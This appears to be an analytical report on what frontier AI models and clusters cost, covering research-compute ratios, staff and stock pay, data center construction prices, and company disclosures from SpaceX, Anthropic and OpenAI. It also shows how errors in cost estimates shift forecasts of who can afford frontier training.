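Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 operations on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, needs 11.2 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $22 million. Denain and Wu allowed 15 to 35 percent utilization for the main training and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At the extremes of those ranges, the same run would cost $12 million or $56 million.

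| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Research computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This estimate is low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments.

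Epoch AI gives $142 million for MiniMax's research computing in the first nine months of 2025, but the $141 million figure is for a full year that includes those months, so one of the periods is probably wrong. If the year cost more than $141 million, MiniMax's share is lower than 22.6 percent. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because the $216 million covers only the computing it rented, and Z.ai owns some servers too.

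The OpenAI figure is older and less direct. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training computing and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8 percent.

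GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the final-run cost. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs.

These results are well above the earlier rule of thumb. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had four pieces of evidence:

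- Smaller versions of GPT-3 used computing equal to at least 14 percent of the main run.
- About 63 percent of the computing for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, went to smaller models.
- The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta, experiments used about half as much computing as training.

Cottier and colleagues counted the computing behind one model, while a company's accounts also include basic research and work on future models. A fast-growing company spends a lot on future models, which makes the final runs of its current ones a smaller share of the total. The 2024 evidence also comes from models trained between about 2020 and 2022, and practice may have changed since then. A multiplier of 2.2 might still suit a single model, but it is too low for a company's yearly research budget.

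For the example run the choice matters more than any hardware price:

| Multiplier | Basis | Research computing, including the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final run only | $0.39 billion |
| 2.2 | Median assumed in 2024 | $0.85 billion |
| 4.4 | MiniMax | $1.7 billion |
| 8.1 | Z.ai | $3.1 billion |
| 10.4 | OpenAI in 2024 | $4.0 billion |

The whole example cluster costs $1.57 billion a year. A developer with OpenAI's ratio would need the cluster for two and a half years to support one 90-day run, so in practice it would need several clusters.

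Estimates should not combine the goodput correction with the company ratios. Where Denain and Wu based their figure for a run on its arithmetic, the rest of the research budget probably already includes the hours lost to failures, so multiplying by both would count those hours twice.

Estimates also depend on what is included in the final run. Many developers now follow the main training phase with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For Beam, the main phase took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, the main phase would cost about $13 million and reinforcement learning about $28 million. An estimate based only on the main phase would miss more than two thirds of the combined computing.

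Failures do less harm in reinforcement learning. About 80 percent of the Beam job's resources went to machines that generated attempts, and Reflection AI could repair those machines while training continued. Only about 16 percent of the failures hit the part of the job that updates the model and forced a full restart.

### Failed runs and useful experiments

Company accounts put all research computing into one figure, whether or not the researchers learned anything from it. A small test that rules out a bad idea is useful because it can keep a developer from trying that idea on the full cluster. Researchers learn almost nothing about the model from time lost to a broken network card.

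Some spending falls between failed runs and experiments. A developer might abandon a large run because the model stops improving, then find the cause and start again. The abandoned run is a loss, but part of its cost paid for the diagnosis. Deliberate restarts, which made up 17.3 percent of the incidents on ByteDance's platform, are similar. Wan and colleagues say their main purpose was to improve the code or test new settings. Engineers also sometimes roll training back several steps to check that new code gives the same results as the old.

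Reflection AI used computing time to make such failures less likely. Before the full run, its engineers tested the final settings at reduced scale and compared speed, memory use and early results with their predictions. They also checked for calculation errors whenever they moved to new hardware. These tests are part of the development cost, but an estimate based only on the final run omits them.

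None of the three companies has published how much of its research computing went to abandoned runs. Denain and Wu note that experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. The 90 percent of OpenAI's spending outside its final runs therefore bought less than 90 percent of the arithmetic.

The cost of the next model will include hardware failures, which recur on every large run, but the developer won't have to repeat experiments whose answers it already knows. Competitors can sometimes learn those answers too, which makes it cheaper for them to catch up.

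DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, according to its report. If DeepSeek had the same ratios as the three companies, its research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. With the 2024 multipliers, the range would be $7 million to $22 million. These are rough guesses because DeepSeek has not published its actual ratio, and they exclude staff pay.

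### Research staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of research staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost including equity (pay in company shares), and about 20 to 33 percent without it. These figures cover researchers, engineers and their managers, while the technicians who run the site are counted in the site's yearly cost.

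To estimate staff costs, the researchers counted the contributors named on each model's paper and guessed what share of their time each had spent on it. For most models they assumed 5 to 80 percent, with a median of 20 percent. They then multiplied by typical pay and project length. They put total pay at $210,000 to $690,000 a year per person, based on two websites that collect salary data.

The staff cost estimates depend heavily on the guess about working time. Gemini Ultra's paper listed 941 contributors, and GPT-4's listed 284. Gemini had the highest staff share, at 49 percent. Cottier and colleagues consider that share unusual, and explain that they may have overestimated the contributors' time and that Google's own chips made the hardware relatively cheap.

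Newer figures come from company accounts. Epoch AI divides the spending of three developers as follows, with stock pay included:

| Spending | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) | $4.1 billion (42%) |
| Computing for customers | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) | $2.7 billion (28%) |
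| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) | $2.9 billion with other costs (30%) |
| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) | counted with staff |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million | $9.7 billion |

The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. The $2.9 billion is what remains after subtracting computing costs, so staff pay must be lower than that.

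Comparing these accounts with the older estimates requires leaving out the cost of serving customers. Staff costs are then 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax, 28 percent at Z.ai, and at most 41 percent at Anthropic. These figures include employees who do no research, such as salespeople, so the share for researchers is lower.

Staff have not necessarily become a smaller part of the cost since GPT-4. MiniMax rents all its research computing and Z.ai rents most of it, while Cottier and colleagues calculated what computing costs an owner. If computing at the two Chinese companies cost half as much, in line with the gap between renting and owning in that study, staff would make up 40 percent of the cost at MiniMax and 44 percent at Z.ai, well inside the older range.

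Nanos and colleagues write that many developers now spend ten times as much on GPUs as on employees. According to the companies' accounts, however, MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on computing as on staff, and Z.ai nearly three times.

A developer that trained on the example cluster might have a different ratio, since a cluster ten times as large does not need ten times as many researchers. But Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284.

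MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for each dollar of research computing, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Applying MiniMax's multiplier of 4.4 to the example run gives $1.7 billion of research computing. Staff at those rates would add $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion, more than the cost of the final run.

### Pay in shares

Stock pay makes all these staff figures uncertain. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a researcher's equity was worth $35,000 to $490,000 a year, while their range for base salaries was much narrower, at $140,000 to $160,000. They warn that equity is especially hard to value at a young company, as OpenAI was when it developed GPT-3. Its shares had no market price, and nobody knew what they would be worth later.

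Company accounts can understate what it would cost to hire the same researchers today. Accountants generally value a stock grant on the day the company makes it and spread that value over the years the employee has to stay. If a researcher receives shares worth $1 million over four years, the accounts show $250,000 a year. They still show $250,000 a year if the share price triples, even though the researcher ends up with $3 million and a rival would have to offer something comparable.

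The right figure therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. An investor estimating how much cash a developer needs can leave out stock pay, since the company issues shares instead of spending money. Existing shareholders still bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the company. An analyst estimating what it would cost a new company to hire the same team should use the current value of the shares.

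For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the cost shares with and without equity imply that stock made up roughly a third to a half of staff pay. On that basis, the developer in the example would pay $0.2 billion to $0.35 billion of its staff cost in stock rather than cash.

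## Checking the estimate against disclosed projects and company accounts

So far, the only support for the example cluster's $6.9 billion price and the $386 million cost of its 90-day run comes from other estimates. Owners rarely publish what they paid, but a few have, and their figures can be used to test whether component-price estimates are too low.

### Reported hardware costs

For hardware, the most direct comparison found estimates that were too high rather than too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* applies a 15 percent discount to its formula, which would otherwise exceed the costs that owners reported by about 18 percent.

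Analysts at the bank Citi implied that Microsoft paid a third less than other buyers. The average discount across all the chips was about 16 percent if Microsoft bought half of them, and 22 percent if it bought two thirds.

Public laboratories have done better still. Oak Ridge National Laboratory got close to half off the GPUs in Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, according to a trade publication that the paper cites. Companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as the national laboratories. Applied to the whole of the example cluster, these discounts give:

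| Discount | Buyer | 100,000 H100s, servers and network |
|---|---|---|
| None | Small buyer at list price | $6.05 billion |
| 15% | Fitted average | $5.14 billion |
| 33% | Microsoft, as Citi implied | $4.05 billion |
| 50% | National laboratory | $3.03 billion |

The last row is close to SemiAnalysis's figure of $3.1 billion for a hyperscaler, so a very large company may now pay about as little as a laboratory once did.

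The reported costs come mostly from public bodies, so the 15 percent is not a reliable guide to private sites. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, so the reported prices come mostly from a part of the field that has shrunk to a fifth, and its buyers get unusual terms. A small cloud company probably pays more than the formula predicts.

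The reported prices also have faults. Some are planned contract values, which may differ from what the owner ended up spending. Others may cover several years of operation as well as the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* excludes cases judged too unclear but acknowledges that some ambiguity probably remains. If a few contracts still include upkeep, the hardware in them cost less than reported, and the true discount was larger than 15 percent.

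For the example cluster, the formula's threefold error range covers both the chip-only figure and the full cost including the site, so comparing an estimate with the formula can't show whether the estimate left something out.

One system in the dataset shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed chip price. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 200,000 chips running by March 2025 at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. The same formula gives $10.3 billion if each chip costs $30,000. So either the formula used a chip price of about $20,400, or the $7 billion came from another source.

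The paper also cites an outside estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for data center construction. At that rate, the site for Colossus, which needed about 300 MW, would cost $3.5 billion, and adding the paper's hardware costs would bring the total to $10.5 billion. Epoch AI, which estimates site costs per watt, also gives $10.5 billion for Colossus at that date. Both figures are estimates rather than disclosed costs, so they could share an error.

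### The rental-price check

Cottier and colleagues also priced the same training runs in two ways, once from purchase prices and once from what cloud companies charged to rent the same chips. For the rental method, they collected 90 historical prices, matched each model to the cloud company its developer had most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and multiplied the hourly price by the run's chip-hours. Costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.5 times a year against 2.4, but the rental method gave totals about twice as high on average.

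They think the rental totals are too high, because developers of frontier models usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. Public rates also have to cover the provider's profit and the cost of hours when nobody is renting. If customers rent a chip 70 percent of the time, the price of each rented hour has to cover the cost of owning the chip for 1.43 hours.

Part of the gap arises because the purchase-price method leaves out interest and the site, which a rental rate includes. In the example, dividing the hardware's price evenly over 5.5 years and adding electricity gives about $1.0 billion a year. Adding interest, the site and its upkeep raises that to $1.57 billion. These omissions explain about half of a twofold gap, and profit, idle hours and the premium for short contracts have to explain the rest.

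The size of the gap also changes with the market. The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, which cost an owner $386 million, or $1.79 each. At the rents of the past few years, the same run would have cost:

| Rent per H100-hour | Market | 90-day run | Compared with owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $367 million | 0.95 times |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $508 million | 1.3 times |
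| $2.75 | September 2026 | $594 million | 1.5 times |
| $8.00 | Shortage of summer 2023 | $1.73 billion | 4.5 times |

This check would have made the component estimate look slightly too high in October 2025 and a third too low eleven months later, even though the cost of owning the cluster had hardly changed.

Large private contracts don't settle the matter either. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, rents out much of xAI's computing capacity. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the number of chips at about 325,000, which works out to $5.27 per chip-hour. It also describes a contract with Google for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, or $11.46 per chip-hour.

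An owner's costs are far below both rental prices. A GB200 chip and its share of the cluster need about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, the owner's cost is about $2.10 an hour. Anthropic pays 2.5 times as much, although some of its chips are older H100s, and Google pays more than five times as much. The fees may cover more than bare chips, and either side can cancel the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, an option customers usually pay for. Even so, the prices mostly reflect the shortage during which the contracts were signed. They can be used to estimate what a training run costs a tenant in 2026, but they are a poor guide to what the cluster cost to build.

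### Stargate Abilene and Hyperion

Construction projects give a cleaner test of the site estimate, because one company often pays for the buildings and another for the chips. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe is responsible for the buildings, the substations and gas generators, and the cooling. Its part is reportedly worth about $15 billion, excluding the servers and network, which Oracle supplies.

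Epoch AI estimates that the complete campus costs $32 billion, including hardware. At $38 million per megawatt of IT power, that corresponds to about 840 MW. The site accounts for $10.1 billion of the total, at $12 million per megawatt. Crusoe's $15 billion is nearly 50 percent more. It equals about $17.8 million per megawatt of IT power, close to Bernstein's estimate of $17 million. The Crusoe and Bernstein figures both include generators that supply power as well as backup, while Epoch AI's $12 million assumes that all the power comes from the grid.

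Dividing by facility power instead of IT power can easily hide this shortfall. The campus's planned capacity of 1.2 GW is probably facility power, since 840 MW of IT power at a PUE of about 1.4 comes to roughly that amount. Dividing $15 billion by 1.2 GW gives $12.5 million per megawatt, which makes the project appear to match the $12 million benchmark closely.

The Abilene campus is to hold roughly 400,000 GB200 chips, which fill about 5,560 racks. At SemiAnalysis's all-in $3.9 million per rack, the hardware costs $21.7 billion, and the $15 billion for the site brings the total to about $37 billion. Epoch AI's figure is 13 percent lower. A chip-only estimate, at $30,000 per chip, comes to $12 billion, only a third of the total. The shortfall in a full build-up is mainly the cost of a power plant.

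Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a second site with a disclosed cost that excludes chips. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop it, with total development costs of about $27 billion. That covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the servers. Meta had described the campus as having more than two gigawatts of capacity, so the cost is at most about $13.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's benchmark is about 11 percent too low for this site if those gigawatts are IT power and, as at Abilene, further off if they are facility power.

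### The $2.7 million megawatt

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a confidential draft of its prospectus dated March 30, listed a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the company's second Memphis data center, a figure that covered the two clusters built there first. It compared this with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had dropped both figures and described the costs only as considerably lower than industry benchmarks. The draft called the site MACROHARD, and the amendment called it COLOSSUS II.

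Some readers treated the $2.7 million as the total cost. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, based on analysis by the data firm PitchBook, compared it with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX would recoup its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. The article adds that at double the cost the payback would take 2.2 months, but doubling a payback of under a month gives less than two months.

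The $2.7 million per megawatt can't include the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceX's public filing describes the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of compute power. At $2.7 million per megawatt, that cluster would cost $567 million, or about $5,200 per chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip and its share of the cluster cost about $54,000. UBS estimates that the newer Rubin GPU costs more than $9,000 to manufacture, and customers pay more than that.

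The estimate of $2.7 million per megawatt is also inconsistent with the company's accounts. SpaceX reported that its AI business increased computing capacity from 0.3 to 0.8 GW during 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital projects. At the estimated rate, the added 0.5 GW would have cost $1.35 billion, about a ninth of that spending.

The draft's benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt also shows that SpaceX's figure excludes IT equipment, because it is very near Epoch AI's $12 million for a data center without that equipment. SpaceX is therefore claiming that it built the shell, power distribution and cooling for less than a quarter of the usual price.

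That is possible, though the draft gives little information to check it against. xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a disused factory, and the second site also began with an existing building. SpaceX reported bringing the first clusters online in 122 and 91 days. The gas turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Mississippi, and SpaceX may not count them, or the batteries, as data center construction. Adding Bernstein's figure of $2.1 million per megawatt for generators and turbines would bring the cost to $4.8 million per megawatt, still well under half the benchmark.

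With the chips included, the payback takes much longer. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $12.9 billion for the 230,000 chips at the first site and $83,000 for each chip at the second, buildings included. If Anthropic uses all of the first site and 95,000 chips at the second, SpaceX spent roughly $21 billion on what Anthropic rents. The fee would repay that in about 17 months, not counting electricity or maintenance. This is still a very good return, but a reader who counted only the building would underestimate the payback time by a factor of almost 20.

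### SpaceX's capital spending

The accounts allow a better test than the deleted figure, because they cover a whole business and auditors have examined the yearly totals. SpaceX reported capital spending in its AI segment of $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all of the company's AI computing is at the two Memphis sites, which Epoch AI has priced separately:

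| Date | AI capital spending since the start of 2023 | Epoch AI's estimate for both sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $18.8 billion | $22.0 billion | 17% above |
| End of March 2026 | $26.5 billion | $31.5 billion | 19% above |

The second estimate includes a cluster that Epoch AI dates to April 6, and SpaceX had presumably paid for at least part of it by then. A full estimate, including the site and network, was thus moderately higher than what SpaceX spent.

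The chip-only method does much worse. By early April the two sites held about 450,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $13.5 billion, half what SpaceX had spent. The later chips cost more than an H100, but an outsider with only a chip count would probably have used $30,000.

Much of the overshoot may come from the building price. Epoch AI's estimate includes about $5.9 billion for the buildings, power and cooling of the first two clusters at Colossus 2. At the draft's $2.7 million per megawatt, they would cost $1.2 billion. Using that figure lowers the March total to $26.8 billion, within about 1 percent of the figure in the accounts.

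That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accounts may contain errors in both directions that don't cancel. The segment's AI capital spending includes servers and offices for the social network X, as well as payments for equipment that was not yet running. But if SpaceX leases some of its chips, their purchase price may appear in the owner's accounts instead.

Timing affects the comparison as much as coverage does. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports spending of $16.4 billion in the third quarter. If second-quarter spending was between that of the first and third quarters, the cumulative total by the end of September was $51 billion to $59 billion. Epoch AI's August estimate for the two sites was $48.7 billion, so the method that looked 19 percent too high in March looks 4 to 18 percent too low in September.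 By then SpaceX was presumably paying for the third building at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2027.

Dividing one year's spending by one year's growth gives even less reliable results. In 2025 SpaceX spent $12.7 billion and its capacity grew from 0.3 to 0.8 GW, which works out to $25 million per megawatt, far below Epoch AI's price. Because both capacity figures are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 GW, which gives $21 million to $32 million per megawatt. SpaceX also measures capacity by what it calls nameplate compute draw. Its 0.8 GW for the end of 2025 is well above the 0.58 GW of IT power that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the two sites, so the two figures probably measure different things, perhaps installed chips in one case and running chips in the other.

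The disclosures do support the method of estimating megawatts from chip counts. Epoch AI's general model uses 1,200 watts per GB200 chip, multiplied by 1.53 for server overhead, which comes to 202 MW for 110,000 chips. SpaceX's figure is 210 MW, 4 percent higher. For the second cluster, of 110,000 GB300 chips, SpaceX gives 220 MW. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 142 kilowatts per rack would give 217 MW.

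The power needs that owners reported for 15 percent of the systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also support the same conclusion, with a correlation of 0.97 between the reported and calculated values. This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because figures for systems that differ in size by factors of a hundred or more will correlate well even if every estimate is off by a third. The SpaceX comparison is stronger evidence because it tests whether the level of the estimate is right.

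### Accounts of companies that rent

An AI developer that rents its computing does not record the price of a cluster in its accounts. At the Abilene data center, Crusoe and its investors have the buildings on their books, Oracle has the servers on its books, and OpenAI pays to use them. OpenAI's accounts therefore include a running cost that covers its suppliers' interest, depreciation and profit.

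This makes the accounts hard to compare with a purchase estimate, but a rough conversion is possible. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that buys 2.5 billion chip-hours, the yearly output of about 285,000 H100s. By the formula, that much hardware would cost $14.7 billion, excluding buildings. If OpenAI paid more per hour, it used fewer chips, and the hardware would have cost less. In either case, reading the $5 billion as the price of OpenAI's research clusters would understate that price by a large factor, even though the figure came from the company's own documents.

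Anthropic's contract to rent computing capacity from SpaceX costs $15 billion a year, more than the $9.7 billion Anthropic was projected to spend in all of 2025. SpaceX's capital spending already includes the chips, so adding a customer's computing bill to its supplier's investment, as a tally of the whole industry's spending might, counts the same chips twice.

Even an owner's accounts have to be broken down by segment before they can be compared with an estimate. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) reported total capital spending of $20.7 billion for 2025. That total includes $8.0 billion for rockets, launch sites and satellites, so using it for the Memphis clusters would give a starting figure 63 percent too high.

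### Announced totals that are too high

Announced costs for new projects tend to be too high, so a component-price estimate will usually look too low beside them. Many announcements include phases that don't exist yet. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026 and projects $58.0 billion for early 2027. The $58.0 billion covers 1,531 MW of IT power. Dividing it by the 946 MW running in August 2026 gives $61 million per megawatt, but the estimate for each date is about $38 million per megawatt.

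The largest totals cover many sites. The $500 billion figure for Stargate is for the whole project, and Epoch AI's $32 billion figure for Abilene is about 6 percent of that. A commitment of that size also depends on financing, permits and demand over several years.

An announced sum can also cover hardware bought more than once. Buildings last about 15 years and servers about 5.5, so an owner who keeps a site fully equipped buys servers roughly three times over the building's life. For the example cluster, building the site and equipping it once costs $6.9 billion. Two later sets of servers at the same price bring the total to $17.2 billion, two and a half times as much. The first figure is the cost of building the cluster, but an announced long-term investment in a region may well be closer to the second.

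The value of a rental contract is an even weaker guide to construction costs. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach about $45 billion by May 2029, and Google's could reach about $30 billion by June 2029. Together they exceed the $48.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates for both Memphis sites. But either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

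Press reports sometimes describe purchases in ways that can lead to double counting. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that xAI would buy 300,000 Nvidia GPUs for Colossus 2 for at least $18 billion, excluding related equipment such as servers. An analyst who accepted that description would apply the formula for servers, network and discount to the $18 billion and get $30.9 billion.

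The $18 billion probably bought whole racks, despite what the source told the newspaper. It comes to $60,000 per GPU, more than the $54,000 that SemiAnalysis gives for a GB200 with its server, network and storage. Most of the site's GPUs are GB300s, for which the complete rack in Data Gravity's small order cost about $69,000 per GPU, and a buyer of 300,000 would expect to pay less. If the price did cover whole racks, only the network between racks, the storage and the site remain to be added, and applying the multiplier for servers would add about $12 billion for parts that xAI had already bought.

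## Forecasting who can afford to train frontier models

Analysts who forecast which developers can still afford frontier training usually start with one estimated cost, assume it grows at a constant rate, and calculate when it will exceed a given budget. An error in the starting estimate therefore changes the forecast date.

### How a cost error moves a date

Let *C* be the true cost today, *g* the factor by which it grows each year and *B* a developer's budget. The cost reaches the budget after *t* years:

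*C* × *g*^*t* = *B*, so *t* = ln(*B*/*C*) / ln *g*

An estimate that is too low by a factor *k* puts *C*/*k* in place of *C*. That adds ln *k* to the top of the fraction, so the forecast date comes too late:

delay in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

The formula does not include the budget, so the delay is the same for a limit of $1 billion as for one of $100 billion. The forecasts below rely on the two growth rates used in the table, 1.9 times a year for the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers and 2.4 times a year for the cost of final training runs.

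| Too low by a factor of | An error of about that size | Delay at 1.9x a year | Delay at 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | Leaving out the site | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 | Using an owner's costs where rental prices apply | 13 months | 9.5 months |
| 2.3 | Counting only the chips of the example cluster | 16 months | 11 months |
| 4.4 | Leaving out experiments, at MiniMax's ratio | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
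| 10 | Leaving out experiments, at roughly OpenAI's ratio | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |

If a cost estimate is too high, the forecast date when a company can no longer afford to train frontier models will be too early. The formula gives $5.14 billion for the example cluster, 1.66 times what SemiAnalysis thinks a hyperscaler would pay. If training costs grow 2.4 times a year, an analyst who used the formula's figure for a hyperscaler would set that date seven months too early.

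These shifts assume that the error stays the same size. The gap between renting and owning is nearly constant, since Cottier and colleagues found almost the same growth rate with both methods. Switching from ownership to rental costs therefore raises the whole trend line but barely changes its slope.

If the omission grows, so that *k* rises by a factor *h* each year, the true cost grows by *g* × *h* and the forecast falls further behind every year. For example, if development needed 2.2 times the computing of the final run at the start of a four-year period and 4.4 times at the end, *h* would be 1.19. If the cost of final runs grew 2.4 times a year, development costs would then grow almost 2.9 times a year.

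The growth rate is also uncertain. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices they had to estimate, raises the central rate from 2.4 to about 3. The difference between 2.4 and 2.9 compounds to a factor of two in 3.7 years. A twofold error in the cost therefore matters more than the uncertainty in the growth rate for a forecast a year or two ahead, but much less for one seven years ahead.

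### The billion-dollar training run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and multiplied by 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost reaches $1 billion in November 2026. The high and low ends of their interval for the growth rate move that date to March 2026 and November 2027.

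Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. The trend put the cost at about $125 million in mid-2024, an eighth of that.

The public record now suggests that the forecast was a little early. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the cost of the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database and finds that it grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is an increase from $40 million to about $400 million, compared with the trend's estimate of about $740 million for the same month. Recorded costs were therefore about eight months behind the trend, and had grown 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the interval.

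But this chart can rise only when someone has enough information to estimate the cost of a new run. Its latest level is close to the roughly $390 million that Epoch AI's mid-range assumptions give for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Either the cost of the largest single run levelled off for well over a year, or developers disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate the cost of newer runs.

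Company spending makes the second explanation more likely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the company's prospectus, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. If final runs took the same share of that spending as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, 9.6 to 22.6 percent, they would have cost $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion.

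OpenAI's budget leads to a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion and estimates that research took roughly half of the company's computing in 2025. If half of the $50 billion goes to research and 9.6 percent of that half goes to final training runs, those runs would cost $2.4 billion over the year.

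Both calculations cover several models and use what the developers pay their suppliers. Halving them to reflect the gap between renting and owning gives $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion for Anthropic's half-year and $1.2 billion for OpenAI's year. A single run has therefore probably cost $1 billion at rental prices by now. By Cottier and colleagues' accounting, the largest run more likely cost several hundred million dollars, and their forecast date looks right to within about a year.

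The forecast was much less useful for predicting who could compete. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's grew threefold. Some of this spending goes to serving customers, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent four times as much on research computing.

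If final runs grew 2.4 times a year, the spending around them grew 1.25 to 1.7 times faster, so the forecast omitted a larger share of spending each year. Someone who took the forecast as the cost of entry would have expected a developer to need about $1 billion at the end of 2026, when the two leading independent developers were each spending around $40 billion to $50 billion a year on computing.

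### The $200 billion system

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts hardware instead of training runs. It starts from xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion in March 2025, and multiplies by 1.9 a year:

| Date | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $14 billion | 0.6 GW |
| June 2027 | $25 billion | 1 GW |
| June 2028 | $50 billion | 2 GW |
| June 2029 | $100 billion | 5 GW |
| June 2030 | $200 billion | 9 GW |

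The $200 billion figure excludes the cost of the site, which the paper lists separately at about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion in all. Including it brings the total to $290 billion. Readers who quote only the $200 billion understate the total by a factor of 1.45 and expect costs to reach any budget limit seven months later than they will.

Prices have also risen since the forecast. It implies $100,000 of hardware for each of two million chips in 2030, but a Vera Rubin rack already costs $110,000 to $126,000 per GPU, depending on how one counts its memory. Foxconn's chairman put the price of such racks at $47 billion per gigawatt, which would bring a 9 GW site to about $420 billion. Part of that price comes from the memory shortage. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a system with the forecast computing power might need less than 9 GW.

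Epoch AI puts the largest site in August 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at $35.8 billion, with 946 MW of IT power. Hardware makes up about two thirds of that cost, or $24.5 billion, which is the level the table gives for June 2027. The table's values may be lower partly because the paper fitted its trend to public and private systems together. According to the paper, company-owned systems alone would give higher values.

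The forecast also depends on the length of training runs, which has been growing 1.4 times a year. If that continues, the largest runs in 2030 could take 16 months. If developers refuse to wait that long, the cost of their clusters will have to grow faster than 1.9 times a year to keep up the past growth in training compute. According to the paper, power will probably be the main constraint, and companies may spread one run over several sites. The cost of the largest single site would then understate what a developer needs to spend.

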